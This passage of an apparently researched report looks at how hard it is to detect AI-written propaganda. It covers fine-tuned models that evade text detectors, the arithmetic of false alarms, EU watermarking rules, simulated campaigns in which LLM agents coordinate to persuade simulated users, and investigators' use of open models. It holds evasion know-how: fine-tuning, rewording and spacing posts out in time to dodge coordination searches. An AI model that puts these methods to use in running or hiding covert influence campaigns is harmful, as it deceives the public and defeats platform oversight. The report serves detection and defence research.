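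| Model | Trained classifier: original model | Trained classifier: tuned model | Tuned posts caught with 1% false alarms | GPTZero: original model | GPTZero: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (open) | 99.0% | 83.8% | 40% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 99.2% | 80.3% | 27% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 99.7% | 74.1% | 14% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 99.9% | 71.6% | 13% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

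Before tuning, the models' posts were easy to recognize. GPT-4o's posts averaged about 210 characters, compared with 140 for the human tweets, and contained far more emojis. The untuned Llama started many posts with "Can't believe". Tuning removed most of these patterns, and GPT-4o's average length fell to about 150 characters.

Investigators will rarely have thousands of posts that they know came from an operator's private model. If the operator tuned an open model, they can download the original and train a detector on posts it generates instead. Classifiers trained this way were right only 50% to 56% of the time on posts from the tuned models.

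Having the original, untuned model helps a little more with Fast-DetectGPT. The detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a machine post above a human one) was between 0.77 and 0.82 when it used the exact tuned Llama model, and between 0.69 and 0.72 when it used the untuned original. For text from tuned GPT-4o, no available model produced an AUC above 0.56, which is close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

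Investigators could also tune a model themselves and train a detector on its posts. Detectors built this way were right about 60% to 78% of the time on posts from a different tuned model. In the best case, accuracy was 78% when the detector was trained on posts from a close relative of the operator's model, compared with 86% when it was trained on posts from the operator's model itself. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that these methods can't detect a private tuned model, which is slightly too strong given the 78% result. But their substitute models were trained on the same collection of tweets as the models they stood in for, and investigators wouldn't have the operator's training data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, no ready-made detector caught more than 5% of the tuned posts.

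The hardest posts to detect came from a closed model, which the researchers had tuned through OpenAI's service. Outside investigators have no more access to a customer's tuned version of GPT-4o than to a tuned Llama on someone's laptop. But OpenAI still holds the tuned GPT-4o, the training examples and the logs, so it could search its records for a suspicious post. Fine-tuning defeats outside detectors whether or not the weights are open, and when a model is self-hosted, no company has records that could identify the text.

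Human readers did no better. The researchers showed 250 people recruited online 30 tweets each, half of them written by humans. Participants were right 61.2% of the time about GPT-4o's posts and 53.9% about its tuned version's. They said they looked for formal language, perfect grammar and too many emojis, but these cues stopped working after tuning. Some participants may not have tried very hard, since the researchers discarded 94 of them for marking text as human despite an obvious giveaway, such as a statement that the writer was an AI assistant. But *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) suggests that newer models are hard to recognize even without tuning. Its participants correctly identified 67.3% of human posts, but they called AI-altered posts human about as often as AI. They recognized posts altered by Gemma 3, an open model with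 4 billion parameters, less often (37.2%) than those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (48.9%).

The detection experiment covered only English tweets and two families of models, all from 2024. The researchers removed links and mentions of other users from every post, because the tuned models wrote unconvincing ones that made detection easier. Real campaigns often need links, which investigators can use to find coordinated accounts.

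### Longer texts, other languages and newer detectors

Most of the later evidence doesn't involve tuned models, but it helps explain when detectors fail. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of posts about disasters, treats social media posts as harder to classify than the long English prose in most earlier tests, partly because of the fine-tuning result. Their short length is a large part of the difficulty. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best classifier's AUC rose by about 7.5% as posts went from 50 characters to more than 150. Posts from smaller models were also easier to detect, which agrees with the ranking in Dawkins's table. An operator who chooses a small model that runs on one graphics card therefore produces posts that are somewhat easier to detect.

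Detectors can fail on short comments even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined how much of Reddit is now written by machines. The first detector couldn't reliably recognize AI-written comments, so the study switched to Binoculars, which is more accurate on short text. Comments from 2024 and 2025 scored almost the same as those from 2021 and 2022. That could mean that few Reddit comments are machine-written, or that the detectors miss the ones that are.

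Articles are much easier to detect. *SlopShape* (2026) describes detectors based on word choice as close to perfect on unedited AI text. Its own detector uses only the structure of a piece. On commercial blog posts from companies not in its training data, it scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, which penalizes both missed machine texts and false alarms. When the same structural features were used to choose among six sources (five AI models and human writers), they identified the correct one for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Long texts may therefore allow some attribution to a model, at least when the true source is among the candidates.

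Fake news sites like CopyCop's publish long articles, so these results matter to investigators. But those articles are often rewrites of human journalism, and detectors do worse on mixed text. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.87 for Binoculars on purely machine-written text and 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT on one kind of mixed text. Judging the content separately from the wording raised the second figure to 0.85. This should help most when the model supplied the ideas, but CopyCop's software takes its facts from existing articles and adds a slant.

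Campaigns also work in many languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that downloaded detectors trained on English missed machine text and flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers think most of these failures are fixable, for example by setting the cutoffs on local human writing, so investigators could get better results with some work. Detectors may do better in languages that models write well. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three existing detectors caught about three quarters of the personalized texts that models wrote in ten languages, from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian.

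Detectors keep improving, but the gains look modest for platforms, which have to keep false alarms very rare. *NormDetect* (2026) cleans up web posts before scoring them. This helped it recognize some machine text without flagging more human posts, but it still missed half of the machine text.

Using large models as judges could bring a bigger change. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) argues, contrary to Dawkins and colleagues, that a frontier model can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. If that holds for a 140-character post from a privately tuned model, it would overturn much of the 2025 result. Tuned posts are a hard test because few of the usual cues remain in them.

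### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly wrong or doubtful flags when machine posts are rare, for the same reason that searches for coordinated accounts do. If a share r of posts comes from machines, and a detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of human posts, the share of its flags that are correct is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million posts (1%) are machine-written, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,900 posts.

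| Share of machine posts caught | Machine posts flagged | All posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 12,900 | 23% |
| 13%, as for tuned GPT-4o with a classifier trained on its posts | 1,300 | 11,200 | 12% |
| 5%, the most any ready-made detector caught from tuned models | 500 | 10,400 | 5% |

A false alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic, too. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an OpenAI detector from the GPT-2 era on 59,947 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.7% of them. The figure was 1.9% for writers who were probably autistic and 1.5% for other users. Machines may have written a few of the flagged posts, but a detector that old is unlikely to be good at finding machine-written text.

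Investigators can improve these odds by judging accounts instead of posts. Suppose the million posts come from 20,000 accounts with 50 posts each, and 200 of the accounts post only machine text. An investigator flags any account with at least five flagged posts. With the detector that catches 30%, a machine-run account would average about 15 flagged posts, so the investigator would find nearly all 200. A human account would average half a flagged post, and only about three of the 19,800 would be wrongly flagged. Even with the 13% detector, the investigator would find about 160 of the 200 accounts, with the same three false alarms.

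That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly among people, and they probably aren't. If 2% of people wrote in a way that set off the detector half the time, and nobody else ever did, the false alarm rate would still be 1%, but about 396 innocent accounts would pass the cutoff and only a third of the flagged accounts would be machine-run. The results for Kazakh and autistic writers suggest that some people trigger more false alarms than others, and Dawkins and colleagues raise the same concern about people with different language skills. Yang and Menczer averaged a detector's scores over each account's tweets and also flagged far too many random accounts. Combining posts helps only if investigators first check how the detector scores many ordinary people who write like the suspects.

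Starting from a group that already looks suspicious for other reasons helps more. If investigators find a cluster of accounts that share links or servers, and half of its posts are machine-written, about 97% of the 30% detector's flags will be correct. Investigators find the campaign through the shared links or servers, and the detector can then show that a model helped write for it.

A post can be written by a model without deceiving anyone. Many ordinary people write with AI and don't mention it. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) estimates that only 0.81% of authors on the blogging site Medium followed the site's policy of disclosing AI assistance. Some people use a model because they aren't fluent in the language of the discussion, which Dawkins and colleagues consider a benefit. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't show whether a post is deceptive. Anthropic's, for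 example, can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. A covert campaign can also publish human writing, as the Burke Institute did when it copied most of its articles.

### Rules on marking AI text

The most relevant law is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide text-generating AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it. The rule has been in effect since August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that amendments gave systems already on the market until December 2, which has also passed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published the amendments in July.

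The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply with the law. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as adequate, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories promise to put an invisible watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Most social media posts are much shorter, so the watermark is likely to be more useful for detecting a campaign's articles than its tweets. According to the code, detection without a watermark is not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

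The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated text only partly covers open-weight models. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* notes that the duty rests with whoever provides the AI system, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not cover general-purpose models themselves. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an early draft of the code suggested building marks into the weights of open models during training. The final version only encourages model developers to add watermarks. This is understandable, since marks in the weights fade quickly with further training, but it leaves it to whoever runs a downloaded model to mark the text.

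Article 50 also requires publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg notes in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* that laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI. A missing label on an ordinary user's post is therefore usually neither illegal nor suspicious. The operators of a fake news network would have to label such text, but they already hide who they are and probably wouldn't comply.

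The rules do give investigators a new tool for hosted models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the watermark, and the company lets regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers apply to use its detector. They could check a suspicious article for Claude's involvement without waiting for Anthropic to search its logs. A match wouldn't identify the customer, because the watermark carries no information about users. The detector also can't recognize text from other companies' models.

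## Simulated campaigns

Dawkins and colleagues could measure exactly what their detectors missed because they had generated the machine-written posts themselves. Researchers who study whole campaigns can rarely do this. Twitter's takedown data, which *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) puts at more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, leaves out the accounts the company overlooked, and Telegram publishes no takedown data.

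Researchers can avoid these problems by creating a campaign themselves, which gives them a complete list of its members ("synthetic ground truth"). But it is hard to make the campaign, and sometimes its audience, behave realistically. Four recent studies try to do this with language models, nearly all of which are open-weight.

### Models playing political characters

The simplest of the four, *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, has no accounts or audience. Olejnik tested only whether small models can stay in character. He wrote eight characters, ranging from far left to far right, each with its own style and tone, and gave them to three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters and to Gemini Nano, a small Google model that comes with the Chrome browser. Each character replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them,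 and to the comment that had changed each poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

A local copy of Qwen3, one of the three open models, then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they matched their character's style, tone and politics. The average score was 4.1 to 4.4, depending on the model. The choice of character affected the results much more than the choice of model. Arguing also made the characters more extreme. Among replies from far-left and far-right characters, 42% to 64% counted as extreme when they answered a post directly, and 69% to 85% when they answered a counterargument.

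Olejnik suggests that this consistency could expose such accounts. A typical character's score for sticking to its ideology varied across topics by only about 6% of its average, so investigators could look for accounts whose opinions and rhetoric hardly change from one conversation to the next.

The idea is plausible, but Olejnik didn't compare the characters with human accounts, and many real partisans are monotonous too. No person checked the grades, and the grader was given each character's description, whereas investigators would have to work out the character from its posts.

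Olejnik also concludes that extreme characters are more consistent than moderate ones and therefore easier to automate. His numbers give this little support. The two characters whose scores varied most were both extreme, and one of them varied by 23%. The ideology score is also biased against moderates because of how he calculated it:

score = 0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker

Adherence and intensity are scored from 1 to 5, and the marker is 1 if the reply contains phrases typical of that ideology and 0 otherwise. A moderate might get 5 for adherence, 2 for intensity and 0 for the marker, for an overall score of 3.6. A perfect extremist gets 4.6.

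### Fifty agents and a hashtag

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small social network resembling X. All 50 accounts ran on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election, and half of them shared the campaign's politics. At each of 50 steps, an account could post, comment, re-share, follow someone or do nothing.

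The researchers ran the simulation ten times in each of three settings. In one, the operators had only their shared goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the last, they also proposed strategies every five steps, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan.

| Measure | Shared goal only | List of teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
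| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% | n/a |
| Similarity of posts within the group (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in which posts the group re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

Orlando and colleagues emphasize that giving operators a list of teammates produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning. But the prompt also told operators that they must actively work with the people on the list and that "Coordination is not optional". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to help them.

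The first setting is better evidence that coordination can arise without such an order. Operators made up nine of the other 49 accounts (18%), but 83% of an operator's re-shares went to them. This isn't very surprising, since they were all promoting the same candidate.

The last row of the table is probably based on fewer runs than the others. The first version of Orlando and colleagues' paper, released in October 2025, used three runs per setting instead of ten. Its figures for re-shares by ordinary users and for how often posts contained the hashtag are identical to those in the published version, so the researchers apparently didn't recalculate them. They did add a larger test with 500 accounts, 100 of them operators. The operators again coordinated more closely when they knew their teammates, but unlike in the small simulation, their comments to each other became hardly any friendlier.

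Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that campaigns coordinated by AI agents could be "much harder to detect". The study didn't test any detection method, and this particular campaign seems easier to detect, because operators overlapped in what they re-shared about two and a half to three times as much as ordinary users did. Coordination networks are designed to find such overlap. The researchers advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together.

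The choice of model mattered more here than in Olejnik's study. Three smaller open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, often struggled to write campaign posts that fit the situation. Models of that size can write a single convincing post, so running a group of agents seems harder.

### A campaign against 10,000 simulated civilians

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much bigger campaign with a smaller model, the open-weight, 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The simulation has 10,000 "civilians", 1,000 operators and a manager that guides the operators in private. The campaign has ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. Several members of the team also wrote the paper on AI swarms with Schroeder.

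Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for every belief the campaign targets. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times, and each time they also ran the same population without operators. They call the difference in score change between the two runs "lift". If trust fell by 0.5 with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, the lift would be 0.3.

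The measured lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of institutions. All three were too large to be chance differences between runs. To interpret them, one has to know how a post changes a belief in the simulation. When a civilian sees a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which side it supports and how persuasive it is. The belief then changes by

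Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

where p is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, and r shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again. The rate λ is a setting for each belief, d is the direction, and γ is the judge's confidence.

Suppose a post attacking public institutions has a persuasiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.4, λ is 0.1, and u and r are both 1. The civilian's trust in institutions then falls by 0.016. With λ at 0.2, it would fall by 0.032, so the size of the lift depends heavily on a number the researchers chose. The lift was also almost certain to be positive, because the rule moves civilians toward whatever persuasive posts they see, and the campaign added 1,000 accounts posting for one side.

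Olejnik and colleagues say that the results don't estimate real persuasion. They haven't compared the simulation with real data or the judge with human ratings. They ran a version with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators only to show that the software works at that size.

The simulation's main value is that it records every step between a post and a change in belief, which no real platform can do. For example, about 90% of processed views of posts about institutions changed a belief, compared with about 30% for posts about Russia or insects. Researchers could also keep the campaign the same and change how the platform chooses what people see. Moderation is an obvious thing to test this way, but the team has left it for future work.

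### A copy of Telegram to test detectors

Of the four, only TeleTwin, by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, was compared with data on real events that had been held back from its setup. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They used the messages from March to May to set up 100 simulated channels, each based on a real channel's posts and habits. The simulated channels ran on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. The researchers then simulated June to August, including the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, by replaying the real messages of 20 official and state media channels and letting the simulated channels react.

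The simulated channels followed the news fairly well. Their daily number of posts about the conflicts had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posted more whenever official channels did. But the simulated channels underreacted to the start of the war. On the first day, real posts about the conflicts rose to 10.6 times their previous level, while simulated posts rose to only 2.2 times theirs, or 3.0 times in a revised version.

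They also wrote too much about the conflicts, which took up 52% of their messages, compared with 27% of the real ones. Messages forwarded by at least four channels were about three times as common as in reality. A simple classifier separated simulated posts from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96.

To test detection methods, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added invented campaigns to the real messages, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which mixed ordinary posts with a false story about fictional organizations or a vague rumor. The table shows the AUC of five methods for campaigns of ten channels. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

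| Signal | Copied text, posted together | Reworded, posted together | Reworded, spread over six hours | Reworded, spread out, with a shared link | Reworded, spread out, one vague post a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Shared links | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Similar wording | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
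| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Rewording defeated only the search for identical text. Searching by timing or links worked as well as before, as long as the campaign's channels still posted together or promoted a website. Searching for similar wording became less reliable, especially for small campaigns, where the AUC fell to 0.63. Searching for similar meaning found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

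The quiet campaign in the last column shows why a high AUC can be misleading. Its channels ranked above most ordinary ones, but on average only one of them was among the ten most suspicious. Posting frequency seems to be the reason, because an equally vague message posted four times a day was easy to find.

Catching quiet campaigns also led to many false alarms. In the hardest case, each channel restated the vague message in its own voice once a day. A cutoff low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or up to about 32 channels. It wrongly flagged 27% to 30% of Iran-aligned channels, alternative-geopolitics channels and aggregators of open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The channels most at risk of being wrongly flagged tend to relay the same sources. Some of these groups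 are small, so the percentages are rough.

The test may overstate how well the search for similar meaning works. It compares posts up to six hours apart, the longest the invented campaigns took to spread a message, but investigators wouldn't know a real campaign's schedule in advance. The test may also have been too hard or too easy in other ways. For example, the campaign channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use older accounts.

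The researchers then repeated the experiment inside the simulated Telegram, where every method failed. The search for similar meaning, which had been perfect on a campaign of this kind, had an AUC of about 0.6. The campaign channels published more ordinary posts this time, which diluted the signal. The main problem, though, was that the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so they already looked like a coordinated campaign.

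When simulated ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these as members of the campaign. The same mistake could happen on a real platform, where people persuaded by a campaign may come to resemble its accounts.

### Differences from a real platform

Simulations with language models often show the sameness that TeleTwin measured. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should check whether agents are as varied as real people before applying the results to the real world, at least when they study something that depends on variety. Detecting coordination depends on it, since a campaign stands out only if other people act independently.

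The similarity of simulated posts can bias a test in either direction. A campaign is too hard to find in an artificial crowd because the accounts all resemble one another. If one model wrote all of the campaign's posts, they may be too easy to find among real messages. Hired writers, several different models and copied journalism would probably produce more variety. But some real campaigns also depend heavily on one model, as CopyCop apparently does, so some of the similarity is realistic.

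Genuine posts may also become more alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that as more ordinary people write with language models, campaigns may stand out less by their meaning. People who polish their posts with ChatGPT would have the same effect, so this doesn't depend on open models.

Simulated audiences are probably too easy to reach. In IO Factory, operators were one in eleven accounts, and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator. In the hashtag study, operators were one in five accounts. By contrast, most campaigns that AI companies have exposed reached few people. Real users can ignore a post, which a model told to join a discussion may be less likely to do.

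None of the four studies includes a platform that suspends accounts. This matters less for TeleTwin, because Telegram moderates little, but it limits how far the others' results apply to X or Facebook. Simulated accounts also have no phone numbers, payment cards or devices, so the tests leave out much of the evidence that platforms use. A method that fails in a simulation might therefore still help a platform that combines it with its own records.

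Open models make these tests repeatable for defenders, and no provider can mistake the experiment for a real campaign. The computing time varies widely. TeleTwin needs about 29 hours on one data-center processor to simulate three months, compared with 668 hours for Icard and colleagues' rewriting test. Each step in the hashtag study took about an hour, so the 30 main runs would have taken 1,500 hours one after another.

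Researchers can't always repeat the tests exactly. Orlando and colleagues published their code, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis share the program that generates their campaigns only with researchers who ask for it, because of the risk of misuse. Propagandists could build similar simulations with the same models, but they need them less because they can test messages on real people. Researchers generally can't do that without deceiving the public.

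## How investigators use open models and what limits them

Investigators outside the platforms and AI companies usually have far more posts than they can read. Language models can sort posts by subject, recognize the same story in different words or languages, extract the claims in a text, and explain why an account looks suspicious. A person would do most of these tasks better on a small set of posts, but can't work through a million by hand.

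### Matching stories on Telegram

For *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) collected 1.35 million messages that 98 public Telegram channels posted between December 2024 and February 2026. They kept the 81,369 messages that channels had forwarded or closely copied from one another. They wanted to identify the pro-Russian storylines in these messages but didn't have enough people to label them all by hand.

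They started from the Propaganda Diary, a catalog of storylines kept by the Ukrainian fact-checking organization VoxCheck. It has 26 broad narratives, such as the West using Ukraine for its own purposes, and 360 specific versions of them. Three people labeled 412 messages, and the researchers scored several models against those labels using F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that really contain a narrative, and recall (R) is the share of messages with a narrative that the model flags:

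F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model flags 100 messages, 80 of them correctly, and should have flagged 160, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62.

The cheapest method to run uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers matched each message to the closest narrative. This scored between 0.37 and 0.51 on the simple question of whether a message contained any narrative. In the final labeling, 36% of messages contained narratives, so a program that flagged every message would score 0.53. The method failed because messages often imply a narrative without stating it. For example, a post about a power cut might suggest that Ukraine can't win but never mention victory.

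Chat models can supply the missing context. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.82 on all 412 messages with some worked examples in the prompt. The researchers tested four closed chat models and no open ones, so the study doesn't show whether an open model would have been good enough.

An open embedding model, BGE-M3, was useful for the simpler task of finding posts that one channel had copied from another without using Telegram's forward button. Vistak and colleagues split the channels into two groups by whether most of their labeled messages carried pro-Russian narratives. Copying crossed between the groups more often than forwarding did, accounting for 2.1% of the matches that BGE-M3 found, compared with 0.35% of forwards. About three quarters of those cross-group matches ran from other channels to pro-Russian ones, which suggests that the pro-Russian channels copied the others more than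 the others copied them.

Companies that monitor state media automate similar work. The claims in InfoOps Bench came from a monitoring system that Quelle and colleagues say has tracked more than 2,100 operations. An open Mistral model judged the responses.

### From Llama 2 to tuned adapters

Deciding whether an account belongs to a campaign is harder than sorting its posts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara, 2023) was an early attempt with Llama 2, run locally to avoid sharing data. The study used four sets of accounts tied to state campaigns, mostly from Twitter's takedown archive. When asked whether a single tweet belonged to an influence campaign, the untuned model had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.70.

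They then averaged the tuned model's verdicts over each account's tweets and reported an F1 of 0.93 for accounts. This figure is hard to believe because the same test had an AUC of 0.76. A classifier that caught 92% of campaign accounts with 95% precision, as the paper reports, would have an AUC above 0.9. The F1 may instead measure how well the model recognized ordinary accounts, which were the large majority. By that measure, a program that called every account ordinary would average 0.92.

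The AUCs are more informative, and the best, 0.91, came from a version of the model that was given only hashtags, links and mentions. When Liu and colleagues later retested the method of judging accounts post by post, without tuning, its average precision was 0.35, compared with 0.23 for random guessing.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Troll*, tried to teach open models what experts look for. They trained four LoRA adapters:

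- One learned to recognize how a writer evaluates people and events, including who is the target and what role the writer plays.
- Another learned whether a post contains propaganda.
- Another learned specific techniques, such as emotionally loaded words or presenting a partisan view as common sense.
- The last learned to separate campaign accounts from ordinary ones directly.

The system takes a weighted average of the four adapters' outputs. During training it learns a score *w*ₖ for each adapter *k*, and the adapter's weight is exp(*w*ₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The adapter for propaganda techniques got the largest weight (0.43) for a Russian campaign against NATO, and the adapter for evaluative language got the largest (0.39) for the Internet Research Agency.

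The table shows F1 scores for detecting campaign accounts, with no labeled examples from the test campaign and with five.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (open), untuned | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4 (closed), untuned | 0.523 | 0.618 |
| Gemma 7B with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.680 |
| MetaTroll, an older specialized detector | n/a | 0.689 |
| Gemma 7B with X-Troll's four adapters | 0.648 | 0.717 |

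A small, tuned open model beat GPT-4, a much larger closed model that nobody had tuned, so this isn't quite a comparison of open and closed models. It does show that an investigator with a few graphics cards and some expert labels can improve on an off-the-shelf service. In another test X-Troll reached 0.885, presumably because it had far more examples to learn from. But all these scores are based on only 358 campaign accounts, which Twitter had already caught.

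X-Troll also highlights the words that led to its verdict and summarizes them. Investigators need explanations like these because a platform or an accused user will want reasons. Tian and colleagues had a language model grade the summaries from 1 to 5, and Gemma's scored about 4.9 for fluency but under 3 for coherence. The highlighting can also help expose mistakes. In one case, the system flagged a genuine user who wrote about geopolitics in abstract terms, and the highlighted words included "human civilization". That would give a reviewer good reason to doubt the verdict.

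### Open and closed models on the same work

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 34 political science tasks such as identifying a text's position, topic or claims. Hilbig ran five open models on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory and compared them with four commercial services. One of those services was DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model he accessed over the internet, so the comparison is between local and remote models rather than open and closed ones.

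The best remote model beat the best local one by an average of 0.015 in F1, though a local model did as well or better on 9 of the 34 tasks. The gap grew with difficulty, from almost nothing on tasks with few categories and short instructions to about 0.05 on tasks with many categories. Vistak and colleagues' task, matching messages to 380 sub-narratives, also has many categories.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open and four closed models on rude, intolerant and threatening posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Each open model could run on one consumer graphics card.

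| Test | Open or local models | Closed or remote models |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbig, simple tasks (F1 of the best model) | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| Hilbig, complex tasks (F1 of the best model) | 0.555 | 0.605 |
| Chou and colleagues, rule-breaking posts caught | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Chou and colleagues, acceptable posts left alone | 91–100% | 93–99% |

Rudeness is easier to judge than membership in a covert campaign, because the evidence is in the post itself. Model size seems to matter more for detecting campaign accounts. Liu and colleagues' timing detector improved when they added gpt-oss-120B, but a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its average precision only from 0.651 to 0.653. The 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120B take up nearly 60 gigabytes even at four bits each, too much for a consumer graphics card.

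*Friend or Foe?* (2026) describes the language of a prompt as an "ideological switch" in open-weight models handling Russian disinformation. If that is right, an investigator might get different labels for the same post by prompting in Russian and in Ukrainian, and should test both.

### Privacy, refusals and cost

Privacy and repeatability are still the main reasons to run a model locally. Hilbig notes that some data-use rules forbid commercial services, and that a company can change how a hosted model behaves without changing the model's name.

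Hosted services also sometimes block the material that investigators need to analyze. Microsoft's Azure service, through which Chou and colleagues reached three of their closed models, blocked between 16% and 18% of the 3,306 posts they tested, depending on the model. Google's filter blocked one post. The researchers could count a blocked post as rule-breaking because they were testing whether posts broke rules, but an investigator who wants to know which narrative a threatening post supports would learn nothing from a block. Chou and colleagues had chosen many of the posts for being offensive, so a typical propaganda collection would probably lose a smaller share. The open models failed in other ways. For example, gpt-oss-20b reasoned past its length limit on 60 posts without giving an answer.

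Cost is a weaker reason to choose an open model. Hilbig's figures allow an estimate of the cost of labeling all 1.35 million messages in the Telegram collection.

| Method | Rough time or charge |
|---|---|
| A person reading one message a minute | 22,500 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B on a laptop | 54 days |
| Qwen3 30B on a laptop, a faster design | 9 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap hosted model | $330 |
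| GPT-5.5, a leading hosted model in May 2026 | $5,800 |

These estimates assume instructions of ordinary length. A prompt describing hundreds of narratives would take longer and cost more in every row except the first. Even so, a newsroom that can legally use a cheap hosted model would save little money by using the laptop instead, and the laptop would be busy for weeks. Hilbig also tried putting ten texts into each prompt, which usually saved time but sometimes failed badly. On one task Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72% of the texts, and GPT-5.5 did nearly as badly on another, so staff need to check the output for such failures.

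### When labeling errors change the conclusion

Investigators often use a model's labels to make comparisons, for example to show that a network pushes a claim more than ordinary users do. These comparisons can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. Suppose 30% of a campaign's posts and 20% of ordinary posts on the same subject contain the claim, and the model catches 80% of the posts that do. The result then depends on how often it flags posts that don't contain the claim.

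| | Campaign posts | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the claim | 30% | 20% |
| Measured share, if the model wrongly flags 10% of the rest in both groups | 31% | 24% |
| Measured share, if it wrongly flags 10% in the campaign and 20% among ordinary users | 31% | 32% |

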